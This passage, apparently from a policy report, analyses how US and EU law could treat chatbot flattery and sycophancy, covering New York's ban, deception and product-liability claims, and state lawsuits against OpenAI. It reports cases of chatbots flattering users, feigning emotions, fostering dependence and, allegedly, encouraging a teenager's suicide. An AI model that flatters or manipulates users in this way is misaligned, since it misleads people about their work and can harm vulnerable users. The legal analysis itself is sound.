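Reply A could also cause legal trouble. It isn't flattery, because its praise is deserved and its criticism is useful. But if the chatbot writes "I loved this passage, though I guessed the ending", it suggests that it has emotions and presents an opinion as its own. It would be safer to write that the dialogue sounds natural and that the first page gives the ending away, which is the same advice but a little less warm.

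An adult who has passed the age check can lawfully receive any of the five under Article 48.

### Where encouragement becomes uncertain

Praise for a correct answer or a real improvement should be safe. Small compliments that people hardly notice are harder to classify. Popular AI asks whether "That's a smart question" is now illegal, and the law contains no direct answer. If the test is whether praise depends on merit, the sentence is flattery only when a chatbot says it about every question. Banning that would outlaw a harmless verbal habit.

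The Future of Privacy Forum asks whether a chatbot that tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that", is offering encouragement or forbidden flattery. Brinsa reports the same example. The ban on simulated emotions probably forbids the sentence either way, because pride is a human emotion. The chatbot could avoid that problem by saying "It was right to tell someone", which is not flattery if it is true.

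Generous praise for young children is the most awkward case. California's allowance for context could protect a chatbot that calls a six-year-old's clumsy drawing wonderful. New York's law has no such allowance, although a court could partly make up for this by reading "flattery" in its ordinary sense, which often implies that praise is excessive or insincere. The same clause applies to 17-year-olds, who can discount compliments much better. CCIA wanted the law to protect only children under 13, but older teenagers are more likely to leave a course because a chatbot admired their writing.

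Because of this uncertainty and the large penalty per violation, many companies will probably remove more praise than they have to. CCIA warns that the restrictions could eliminate special education tools that use emotional engagement to motivate pupils. The flattery clause alone would not do that, because such tools can still praise real progress, but it might when combined with the bans on emotional appeals and on using old personal information. Some opponents also object on free-speech grounds.

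### The start date and possible changes

Under the signed text, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the date that Yanes, Levy and LaCasse all report. Bot Mutiny could not reconcile the text with a news report that gave 1 June 2027. It also notes that the Senate's page for the law lists an approval memo, which might change the date.

The ban could start later because New York governors can negotiate "chapter amendments", which change the wording of a bill the legislature has already passed, even after it adjourns (MultiState, *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*). In 2025, Hochul agreed to sign the RAISE Act, a law on AI developers, after legislators accepted changes that essentially rewrote it, according to City & State (2025). An amendment to Article 48 could postpone the ban or restore the comparison with safety, but neither change has been publicly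 confirmed, so companies have reason to prepare for 1 January.

The attorney general could reduce the uncertainty without new legislation. She has had the power to issue any rules needed to carry out and enforce the law since the day Hochul signed it, but Bot Mutiny had found none by 30 October. A rule could define flattery as praise that a chatbot gives regardless of merit, and explain how companies should treat routine courtesies and praise for very young children. But she does not have to issue one, and a rule that permitted all harmless flattery would be hard to reconcile with the legislature's decision to remove the reference to safety.

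## Using existing law on deception and defective products

New York's legislators banned flattery without defining it. Another view is that regulators don't need the word. Consumer law already forbids businesses from misleading people or unfairly injuring them, and product liability law already makes companies pay when badly designed products injure people. "No law has an AI exemption", the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, writes in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

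There are good reasons for this view. The rules against flattery in Washington, California and New York mainly protect children, whereas consumer law also protects adults. Most consumer law doesn't require proof that anyone intended the harm, so it suits flattery that a model picked up in training. It also isn't limited to a list of techniques. Reply C, which tells the user to quit the course, matches nothing on Washington's list, but a general ban on unfair practices might cover it. And consumer law applies only to people in business, so it already distinguishes a shopkeeper who praises a drawing from a grandmother who does.

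But a chatbot company is always in business, so that last distinction can't separate its chatbot's wrongful compliments from the rest. The laws on deception, unfair practices and defective products might do so.

### Deception and the puffery rule

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, calls a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, and if the misleading point is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer does about a product. When a company targets children, the FTC asks how an ordinary child would understand the message. State laws are similar. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI relies on a state supreme court test that covers any "representation, omission, or practice" likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment.

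A company's first defence would be puffery. Courts let sellers boast in vague terms because no sensible buyer relies on such boasts. In 2000, for example, a federal appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery when it stood alone. The compliment "One of the finest stories I have seen" is about as vague as that slogan.

But puffery is praise for the seller's own goods, and buyers discount it because they know it comes from the seller. Reply B praises the user's story, and it comes from a system the user asked for an opinion. Florida's complaint quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promoting GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". A company could call that slogan puffery too, but it would then be arguing that nobody should believe its advertising or its product's replies.

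In *Vokes v. Arthur Murray* (1968), a Florida appeals court considered a dance studio's flattery of a customer. A 51-year-old widow alleged that the studio had kept telling her she was a promising dancer, although she had no aptitude and could hardly hear the beat. She had bought 2,302 hours of lessons for about $31,000. The trial judge dismissed her case, but the appeals court revived it, holding that an opinion may count as a statement of fact when the speaker knows much more about the subject than the listener. The court described the studio's conduct as "flattery, false praise, excessive compliments, and panegyric encomiums".

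*Vokes* is the best precedent for treating praise of a customer differently from praise of a product, but it also shows the limits of deception law. The studio used compliments to sell lessons, so their effect on a purchase was obvious. Reply B sells nothing, and leaving a course is not a decision about a chatbot. Under the FTC's test, a regulator would probably have to argue that such praise keeps people using the service or paying for it.

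One way around this difficulty is to look at what the company told its customers instead of what the chatbot told the user. If a company advertises honest feedback on writing and its chatbot praises everything, the advertisement is misleading and plainly material to anyone deciding whether to subscribe. A company that says nothing about how its chatbot gives feedback may be guilty of a misleading omission. A judge doesn't have to decide how good a particular story is, because the complaint is that the chatbot would praise any story. The drawback is that the company can cure the deception by disclosing that its chatbot praises everything, and then let it go on flattering people.

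### Unfair practices

Under federal law, a practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

- It causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

Disclosure doesn't automatically solve a problem of this kind, so an unfairness claim may be the stronger route against flattery. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, from the legal newsletter theinnovationattorney, describes how such a claim might apply to the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew four days after releasing it. In its analysis, a company may have been unfair to every user who received a sycophantic answer "on a matter of consequence" if it designed its product to favor approval over accuracy, knew about the conflict and tested too little.

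Under the FTC's policy since 1980, an unfair practice must cause substantial injury, but a small harm to a large number of people can be enough. The European Commission, by contrast, interprets the AI Act as not allowing trivial effects on a million people to be added together. Under the FTC policy, emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. Losing money on a bad business plan would therefore count more readily than becoming vainer or drifting away from a friend, though such harms are much of what worries people about flattery.

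It is hard to say whether users can avoid the injury. An adult can ask the chatbot for a harsh review or show the story to a friend, but these precautions help only someone who already suspects that the praise is worthless.

The company would also point to the benefits, since many people like an agreeable chatbot. The fair comparison is with a chatbot that is just as warm but more candid, like the one that gives reply A. If users get most of the same comfort from A, flattery adds little benefit to weigh against the harm. This part of the test comes closer than most of the new statutes to addressing what separates flattery from friendliness, because it involves comparing the benefit with and without the falsehood.

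Some states also use an older formula. Florida's covers any practice that "offends established public policy" and is immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious. This gives regulators more discretion, but engineers can't use it to determine how much praise is too much.

### Defective products and the private suits

Product liability law lets people sue when a defective product injures them. Under one common test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under another, a court weighs the design's risks against its usefulness and often asks whether a safer alternative was feasible. A company can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger it knew or should have known about.

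Sycophancy fits the second design test fairly well. A company can hardly claim that a less flattering chatbot was impossible if it was running one a week earlier, as OpenAI was before it released the GPT-4o update. A warning would also be cheap to add, but it might do little to weaken the effect of the flattery.

A chatbot may not be a "product," since courts have traditionally reserved the term for tangible goods and have not treated the ideas in a book as a defect. The most important ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which the mother of a 14-year-old boy brought after he died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, treating the Character.AI app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions in it. A single compliment looks like expression, so a plaintiff would have to base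 the case on the chatbot's trained tendency to compliment everyone, which looks more like design. The ruling decided only that the case could go on, and *Garcia* never reached a jury. Google and Character.AI settled suits in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026).

Sycophancy is more central to *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025. Adam Raine's parents plead design defect, failure to warn, negligence and unfair competition. They list heightened sycophancy among the features of GPT-4o that they say fostered their son's dependence, along with persistent memory and human-like displays of empathy. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death, and says that he broke its terms of use and that the chatbot urged him to seek help more than a hundred times. The plaintiffs in seven more suits, filed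 in California on 6 November 2025, called the model "dangerously sycophantic".

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation, filed four more complaints against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, adding to the dozen it had already filed with other lawyers. The California courts are handling many of these cases together as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, and Tech Justice Law expects the new ones to join them. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether sycophancy makes a chatbot defective.

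Even a victory for the Raines might not settle that question. Their strongest allegations are that ChatGPT helped their son plan his death and discouraged him from letting his family find out. A jury could find the product defective on those grounds without deciding whether it had been too agreeable. Product liability also usually requires physical injury or property damage, so someone whose only loss was a year's tuition, spent because a chatbot praised their writing, would have little chance of winning.

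### The attorneys general's letter

State attorneys general (2025) combined all three routes in a 9 December letter to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies. They called sycophantic outputs dark patterns and reminded the companies of existing duties to warn users, to keep defective products off the market and to refrain from "unfair, deceptive, or unconscionable acts and practices". They believed that companies might already be violating these duties by allowing widespread "sycophantic and delusional" outputs.

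The letter defines an AI model as sycophantic when it "single-mindedly pursues human approval". The model may do this by exploiting quirks in its human evaluators, especially by being "overly flattering or agreeable", but also by validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions or reinforcing negative emotions "in ways that were not intended". This definition is broader than flattery and would include reply C. It also treats sycophancy as an accident of training, so developers could not defend themselves by saying that nobody designed it. The word "overly" still leaves open how much agreement is too much.

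"Delusional" outputs are those that are false or likely to mislead, including human-like ones. A court would need a narrower definition, because this one covers every factual mistake and even a chatbot's remark that it is glad to help.

The attorneys general made sixteen demands and asked companies to commit to them by 16 January 2026. They wanted companies to test models for harmful sycophancy before release, display a permanent warning beside the box where users type, recall products whose dangerous outputs they could not stop, and notify users who had been exposed. The letter creates no new duties. It is legally useful mainly because recipients will find it harder to claim later that they didn't know of the danger.

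Within weeks, in January 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue Character.AI, under state laws on privacy and on unfair or deceptive acts. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes the complaint as a template that other states can adapt to their own statutes. On 12 June, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states, seeking information about sycophancy, among other things (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). OpenAI said it was cooperating (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*).

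### Florida and eight other states against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The ten counts include violations of the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, negligence and strict liability, as ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports.

The Florida Attorney General calls sycophancy a "design feature" and alleges that OpenAI profits when ChatGPT affirms whatever users tell it. The feature was allegedly meant to keep people talking longer, "regardless of truth or safety". The complaint cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations, which found that ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio proves little by itself, because the right answer to many of users' questions is yes.

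Its main example is Allan Brooks, who had never completed high school and had been discussing mathematics with ChatGPT. The chatbot told him he was articulating what some of the most advanced thinkers were "only beginning to whisper". Over several weeks it persuaded him that he had broken modern cryptography, and assured him he was not imagining it. Former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler examined the logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86 per cent of their communications and flattered him in 91 per cent. ChatGPT also told Brooks that he would need a paid subscription to work out his theory fully, and he bought one immediately. His case resembles *Vokes*, with a chatbot in place of the dance studio, and is the strongest evidence in the complaint that flattery can be an ordinary consumer wrong.

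Yet the first three counts, which cover unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices, don't list sycophancy among the unlawful acts. The nearest items are features that promote "compulsive, prolonged, and unhealthy use" and false displays of human emotion that earn users' trust. The deception count is mainly about OpenAI's claims about safety, testing and reliability. The lists are only examples, and each count incorporates the earlier allegations, so Florida can still argue that flattery is unlawful in itself. But its lawyers evidently preferred to use flattery as evidence of a better-established wrong. If they win, the judgment may do little to clarify how agreeable a chatbot can legally be. Penalties run up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and "wilful" includes cases where the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

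On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. The lawsuits share lawyers and large passages of text. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the main allegation is again that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, and the states cite sycophancy and mimicked emotion as evidence that it tried to manipulate users and build dependency. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI designed the chatbot to be "overly agreeable" so that users would trust it and spend more time with it.

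The statutes differ from state to state. Nebraska relies on its Consumer Protection Act, Uniform Deceptive Trade Practices Act and Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026). The third is a recent law for children's online services, so even this suit doesn't rest entirely on older general laws.

OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted policies that apply to the whole industry, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Its call for industry-wide policies is a fair criticism of relying on lawsuits, because nine state courts may reach different conclusions about the same chatbot, and a settlement binds only the company that signs it.

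### Consumer law in the European Union

The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive requires neither a purposeful technique nor significant harm, the two hardest parts of the AI Act's ban. A practice is misleading if it deceives or is likely to deceive the average consumer about something such as a product's main characteristics, and is likely to cause a "transactional decision" that the consumer would not otherwise have taken. A practice is aggressive if harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly impairs the consumer's freedom of choice. Undue influence means using a position of power over someone to pressure them.

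Leaving a course is not a transactional decision, so the directive has the same gap as the FTC's test. The European Commission's 2021 guidance narrows this gap by treating a decision to keep using an online service as transactional. Flattery that keeps people talking could then fall under the directive, even if they buy nothing.

The directive also permits puffery, meaning exaggerated statements that advertisers don't intend literally. But the directive protects people who are especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or "credulity", if the trader could reasonably foresee the effect on them. Few legal texts come so close to describing the people most susceptible to flattery. The Commission does not treat these three causes as a complete list, so loneliness may also count, although it doesn't under Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act.

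SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC are less hopeful. They consider the directive's approach outdated for digital products and note that enforcement is spread among national authorities. A rule designed for a shopper at the moment of purchase does fit awkwardly with a companion whose influence builds over months.

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act probably adds little against flattery. It forbids online platforms to design or operate their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. But the Act defines an online platform as a service that stores users' content and spreads it to the public, which a private conversation with a chatbot does not do. A service on which users publish characters for others might qualify, but even then Article 25 does not apply to practices that the 2005 directive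 already covers.

The planned Digital Fairness Act could fill some of these gaps. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC want it to ban addictive features and exploitative personalisation. The Commission finished a public consultation in October 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would still have to agree on the text, so the Act will not take effect for some time.

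New product liability rules will apply sooner, to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The 2024 directive containing them expressly treats software as a product and allows compensation for medically recognised damage to psychological health. A user diagnosed with such an illness after months of flattery from a chatbot could sue without first persuading a court that the chatbot is a product. The court would still have to decide whether the chatbot was defective and whether the defect caused the illness.

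### The five replies under existing law

Reply A is lawful everywhere. It misleads nobody, and a company that advertised honest feedback would be delivering it.

Reply B, the extravagant praise, could plausibly count as deception if the company markets the chatbot as a writing coach or a source of expert advice. Without such marketing, an adult's case is weak, because the praise isn't used to sell anything and any loss from leaving a course is hard to trace to it. Product liability helps only if someone suffers an injury of the kind it covers. Puffery is a weaker defence when the user is 15, since a court can consider how a teenager would understand the compliment.

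Reply C gives bad advice openly. "Real writers trust their instincts" is an opinion, so it is hard to call it a false statement. An unfairness claim fits Reply C better than a deception claim, though one bad answer would not be enough to support it. If a company knew that its chatbot regularly urged young people to abandon their education, the injury could be substantial, and the advice has no obvious benefit.

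In reply D, the chatbot acts hurt when the user says goodbye, which falsely implies that it has feelings. Florida already alleges in court that false displays of human characteristics are deceptive. A company would answer that a reasonable adult knows software has no feelings to hurt. That argument is more convincing for an adult who has read a notice than for a child. In the EU, reply D may also count as undue influence, because it presses the user to keep using the service.

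Reply E is the easiest case. The praise is false, the company gains from it, and the user pays, much as the widow in *Vokes* did. If the story is superb, the compliment is true and the answer is less certain. But the compliment still implies that the chatbot has judged the story on its merits. A regulator who could show that every user hears the same compliment before being asked for money could reasonably argue that the implication is misleading.

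## The case that no legal wording can draw the line

"You have real talent" can be flattery, encouragement or a plain statement of fact, and nothing in the sentence shows which. Some critics conclude that no statute can separate flattery from friendliness, so any wording will either miss flattery or forbid kindness, and companies will have to guess where the limit is.

The law professor Eric Goldman holds a strong version of this view about laws on children's use of social media. In April 2026, a federal judge blocked Arkansas's Act 900, which required platforms not to "evoke any addiction or compulsive behaviors" in minors. In *Court Enjoins Another Arkansas Segregate-and-Suppress Law*, Goldman (2026) predicts that legislators could redraft the law to meet the judge's concerns, but "they will still fail". Act 900 wasn't a chatbot law, but it came close to this report's subject by listing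 an "artificial sense of accomplishment" and bots that appear human among its examples of addictive practices.

### Vagueness

The Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) objects directly to the wording on praise in Washington's House Bill 2225. The libertarian think tank sent this comment to legislators on 26 February, a month before the governor signed the bill. The bill didn't define "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment", so the Reason Foundation expected courts to judge it by tone, context and intent. It predicted that judges would reach inconsistent answers and that companies would cut harmless conversation to be safe. The signed law kept the phrase and still doesn't define "excessive", so the objection applies to it too.

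The Business Council of New York State, an employers' association, opposed New York's chatbot bill on similar grounds. Its memo, *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, gives the example of an AI tutor that says "I think you did a great job on that answer." The example concerns a ban on personal opinions and emotional appeals, which is separate from the one on flattery, and the memo never mentions flattery. The memo was written before May 2026 about an early version of the bill, but legislators kept the ban on opinions. The tutor's sentence is still risky under the signed law because "I think" presents the praise as an opinion. Without those two words it would be safer, and it would be flattery only if the tutor also praised bad answers.

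American courts can strike down a law as void for vagueness, under the constitutional guarantee of due process, if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids or if it is so open-ended that officials can enforce it as they please. The existence of some hard cases is not enough, since almost every law has them. Courts are stricter when a law restricts speech or carries criminal penalties, and more lenient when it regulates business and carries only civil ones. In *Coates v. City of Cincinnati* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made it a crime for groups on a sidewalk to behave in a manner "annoying" to passers-by, because people are annoyed by different things. A law against excessive praise could be vague in the same way, because people also differ about how much praise is excessive.

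Yet courts routinely apply terms that are no more exact. California's elder-abuse law defines undue influence as "excessive persuasion" that overcomes someone's free will and produces an unfair result. The court considers how vulnerable the victim was, what authority the other person seemed to have and what tactics they used, which can include affection. In workplace harassment cases, courts ask whether a reasonable person would find the conduct hostile or abusive, although the same remark can be a joke between friends or part of a campaign of harassment. In 2015, a federal appeals court rejected the Wyndham hotel group's argument that it lacked fair notice that careless data security could be an "unfair" practice.

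These comparisons show that "excessive" could be workable, but each of the familiar terms has a limit that New York's ban on flattery lacks. Undue influence requires an unfair result, harassment must be severe or pervasive, and an unfair practice under federal law must cause or threaten substantial injury.

Courts also usually apply these terms to one relationship after the event, whereas a chatbot company has to decide in advance for millions of users. This difference mattered in March 2026, when the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled on California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, a law on children's privacy and online safety. The state argued that companies could learn from family law what "best interests of children" meant. According to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026), the court rejected this because a family judge decides about a particular child,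 while a company must make predictions about children as a class. The court also found "materially detrimental" and "well-being" too vague. Tech Policy Press' *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* lists "sleep loss, distraction, or hurt feelings" as the court's examples of uncertain harms.

The code's language on companies' state of mind did not fix its vagueness. In Washington, the words "designed to" may likewise not be enough to make "excessive" clear.

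Supporters of regulation read the decision more narrowly. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity* stresses that the court objected only to certain terms. The chatbot laws have an advantage over those terms because they describe a kind of reply instead of an effect on a child's life. A company can show its chatbot a good story and a bad one and compare the praise, but it can't observe a child's well-being next year. Someone accused of harassment can't rerun the conversation to make such a comparison. If a law defined flattery as praise that stays the same when the work gets worse, engineers could test for it. Washington's ban on promoting "inappropriate" emotional dependence is harder to defend because it is about as open-ended as "best interests".

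Act 900 also made platforms liable if a practice evoked addiction in a single child, even if they could not have foreseen it with reasonable care. New York's ban on flattery has the same flaw, contains an undefined term, and restricts what chatbots tell people, so it is more vulnerable to a vagueness challenge than the rules in Washington and California.

### Free speech

Even a perfectly clear ban on flattery might violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech from American governments. Courts presume that a content-based law, one that restricts speech based on its subject or message, is unconstitutional. They apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. A ban on flattery looks content-based, because an official has to read the reply to know whether it is illegal.

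It also doesn't help much that flattery is often false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. Fraud is one of the few traditional exceptions to free-speech protection, so a state can more safely punish reply E, which uses praise to sell a subscription, than reply B, which only overpraises the story.

All this assumes that a chatbot's output is speech. Character.AI's maker argued that it was when it asked a federal judge in Florida to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over a 14-year-old's suicide. Judge Anne Conway declined in May 2025. Mintz's *AI Law Moratorium Faces Senate Hurdles* (2025) quotes her finding that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". She left open whether such words could be speech, the Free Speech Center reports, because she was "not prepared"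 to decide that they were "at this stage". She also allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive them. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* calls this a "punt". The case has since settled, according to midwesterncitizen's *When Chatbots Talk*, so no appeals court will review the ruling.

The ruling drew quick criticism, including from AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025). The free-speech group FIRE argues that chatbot output is protected because of the rights of the developers who design the system and the users who choose what to ask it. America First Policy Institute's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* replies that, unlike a library, a chatbot can encourage a child to fall in love with it and to hide this from her parents.

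The users' right is probably the firmer basis for protection, since it doesn't depend on whether anyone at the company meant to express anything. But it is less helpful for defending flattery. Someone who asks for an honest opinion of her story wants one, and a right to receive the answer hardly includes a right to be misled about how good the story is.

If output is speech, *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) helps the sceptics. The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for a Colorado counsellor who offered only talk therapy. Colorado let counsellors support minors who were exploring their identity or changing gender, but forbade attempts to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. The Court held that this law, when applied to talk therapy, discriminated by viewpoint, which is even harder to justify than other content-based restrictions. It reached this conclusion even though the state described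 the talk as treatment and the law applied only to licensed professionals. The Court sent the case back because the lower courts had applied too weak a test.

A chatbot company could argue that New York also permits only one side of a conversation, because a chatbot may tell a 15-year-old that her story is weak but not that it is wonderful. The parallel is imperfect, because Colorado took a side on a contested question, while New York's ban applies to every subject and allows deserved praise. A court might therefore decide that the ban doesn't discriminate by viewpoint, but it would still be content-based and subject to strict scrutiny.

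Protecting children from serious harm is a compelling interest, so New York's difficulty would be showing that the law is narrowly tailored to it. A ban that also covers false praise for a poem restricts more than safety requires. The January version of the bill included a comparison with the user's safety that would have helped the state show this, but legislators removed it.

The Supreme Court also distinguished ordinary malpractice claims, which leave "breathing room" for speech because the patient must prove that a breach of duty caused an injury. By the same reasoning, a product liability suit over a sycophantic chatbot should withstand a free-speech challenge more easily than a flat ban on flattery.

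Other recent decisions favour states that protect minors. Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice Sues Virginia Over Social-Media Age-Verification Law* (2025) reports that the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check ages, and let Mississippi enforce age checks on social media while a lawsuit continued. In June 2026, another federal appeals court ruled for Ohio over its social media law for minors. Masnick and Gellis, in *netchoice*, criticise that decision as the product of a moral panic. But these laws mainly control who can use a service, and the Texas case concerned sexual material that states may keep from children. Flattery is not in that category, and in 2011 the Court refused to add violent video games to it. The decisions therefore support New York's age checks more than its ban on flattery.

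### Challenges in court

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued to block a state companion-chatbot law, but two other suits raise related questions. In April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports that the complaint relies mainly on free speech and equal protection. Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado’s AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* adds that xAI calls the law unconstitutionally vague because it leaves key terms undefined.

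Dickerson (2026) reports in *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws* that the technology trade group NetChoice sued New York in November over the SAFE for Kids Act, a law on social media feeds. New York's chatbot bill borrowed its permitted age checks from that Act, so the outcome of the suit could indirectly affect the chatbot law.

A company or trade group will find it difficult to challenge a whole chatbot law before anyone enforces it. In the Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), NetChoice had to show the full range of situations that California's design code covered, and that the unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed the rest. It failed because it offered no evidence about ride-sharing and ticketing services, which the code might also cover. Challenging a law that covers chatbot tutors, assistants and companions would likewise require evidence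 about all of them. But the Ninth Circuit contrasted the code's coverage with a reporting duty that raised the same free-speech issue for every business. A flattery clause resembles the reporting duty because it applies only to what chatbots tell people. Opponents may therefore do better to challenge that clause alone.

### Whether these laws regulate product design

Supporters can reply that the laws regulate product design rather than opinions. New York's law, for example, forbids "design features" that generate flattery. This kind of argument has had some success. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation* (2025) reports that the court refused to block a ban on showing minors addictive feeds without parental consent. NetChoice had not shown that such feeds were expressive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over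 Social Media Access Law*.

In the same case, however, the court found that California probably could not make platforms hide "like" counts from minors by default. A like count does little except show approval, so it is closer to a compliment than a feed is.

Arkansas did worse with a law against algorithms and design features that could cause users to become addicted, develop an eating disorder or die by suicide. MediaPost's *Arkansas Social Media Law Likely Violates First Amendment, Judge Rules* reports that a federal judge blocked the law in December 2025 because its provisions "clearly impose content-based restrictions on speech". *Chiles* also makes it harder for a state to avoid the First Amendment by calling speech something else.

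The design argument is weak where a law identifies the forbidden feature only by the replies it produces, as New York's does. It is stronger for rules about how companies build chatbots. A state could forbid companies from rewarding longer conversations in training, and an inspector could check this without reading the chatbot's compliments. But xAI argues in its suit that developing a model is expressive too, so companies might challenge even this rule.

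These free-speech arguments concern American law, and the First Amendment does not apply in Europe or China. The EU also protects freedom of expression, but its courts allow restrictions that are proportionate to a legitimate aim.

### Colder chatbots and lonely users

The over-correction argument is that even if every court upholds the laws, prudent companies will make their chatbots colder than the law requires. In New York, a company risks a heavy penalty if its chatbot praises a child too generously, but no penalty if the chatbot withholds praise she deserves. The Business Council warned that a ban on unprompted emotional questions would stop mental health check-in tools from asking "How are you feeling?" The signed law still restricts asking minors such questions. Adults may lose something too, either because they refuse an age check or because the company runs one cautious chatbot for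 everyone, and people with few friends have the most to lose.

In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) cite earlier studies in which chatbots improved people's mood in the short term and made them less lonely, but their own results are less encouraging. They surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI and analysed chat histories from 237 of them. Companionship was the main reason for using it for 11.8 per cent, but 51 per cent described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Users with fewer close contacts were more likely to seek companionship, and those who sought it reported lower well-being, especially if they used the chatbot intensively or confided in it a lot.

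This doesn't show that companion chatbots make people unhappy, since unhappy people may be more likely to seek one. Heavier use of chatbots in general went with higher well-being. But if chatbots made up for missing friends, one might expect companionship with them to weaken the link between having few friends and feeling worse, and Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that it did. Their study covered adults on one platform, whereas most American rules on flattery protect children.

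More importantly, neither their study nor the earlier results they cite show that the comfort comes from flattery. Someone may feel less lonely because the chatbot answered at midnight and remembered her sister's name, not because it called her story a masterpiece. A chatbot can be both warm and candid, as reply A is, and a ban on flattery alone would leave most of this comfort intact. The over-correction argument is more convincing against New York's neighbouring bans on simulated emotions, emotional appeals and old personal information, which restrict warmth. Its strength against the flattery clause depends on whether developers can remove flattery without accidentally removing warmth.

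### What better drafting could fix

Legislators could fix much of the vagueness. They could define flattery as praise that does not vary with the quality of the work, require a pattern instead of a single reply, and protect companies that test their chatbots and correct what they find. New York could let companies fix a first violation before paying a penalty, and The Business Council criticised the lack of this option. It could also drop the ban on opinions, so that a tutor could say "I think" again. These changes would also reduce over-correction, because companies would have less reason to remove harmless praise.

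The Reason Foundation would go further and replace judgements about tone with concrete duties, such as telling users that the chatbot is not human and having a protocol for suicidal users. These duties are much clearer, but a chatbot could comply with all of them and still call every user's story brilliant.

Even a compromise that required companies to assess the risk of flattery before releasing a chatbot might violate the Constitution. The Ninth Circuit held in 2024 that the design code's duty to assess and reduce risks to children was probably unconstitutional, and Cooley notes that it remains blocked. California's new chatbot law contains a similar duty, which may be open to the same objection.

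No definition can remove the need to judge the work being praised. Even a test that compares a chatbot's praise for good and bad stories requires someone to decide which stories are good. Testers can use obvious cases, such as a competent story and a deliberately spoiled version of it, but the quality of a mediocre story by a 15-year-old will remain a matter of opinion.

Legislators also can't fully overcome the free-speech objection through better wording if courts treat chatbot output as speech. Describing the forbidden praise more exactly makes a law less vague, but the law still restricts speech based on its content. Legislators could improve the law's chances in court by requiring proof of serious harm, as the EU does, but reply B would then usually be lawful.

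## Whether flattery can be measured apart from warmth

The critics are right, and no definition of flattery will work in practice, unless testers can tell a flattering chatbot from a merely friendly one. If they can, a company can find out before release whether its chatbot flatters people, and can fix that without making it cold.

### How researchers measure sycophancy

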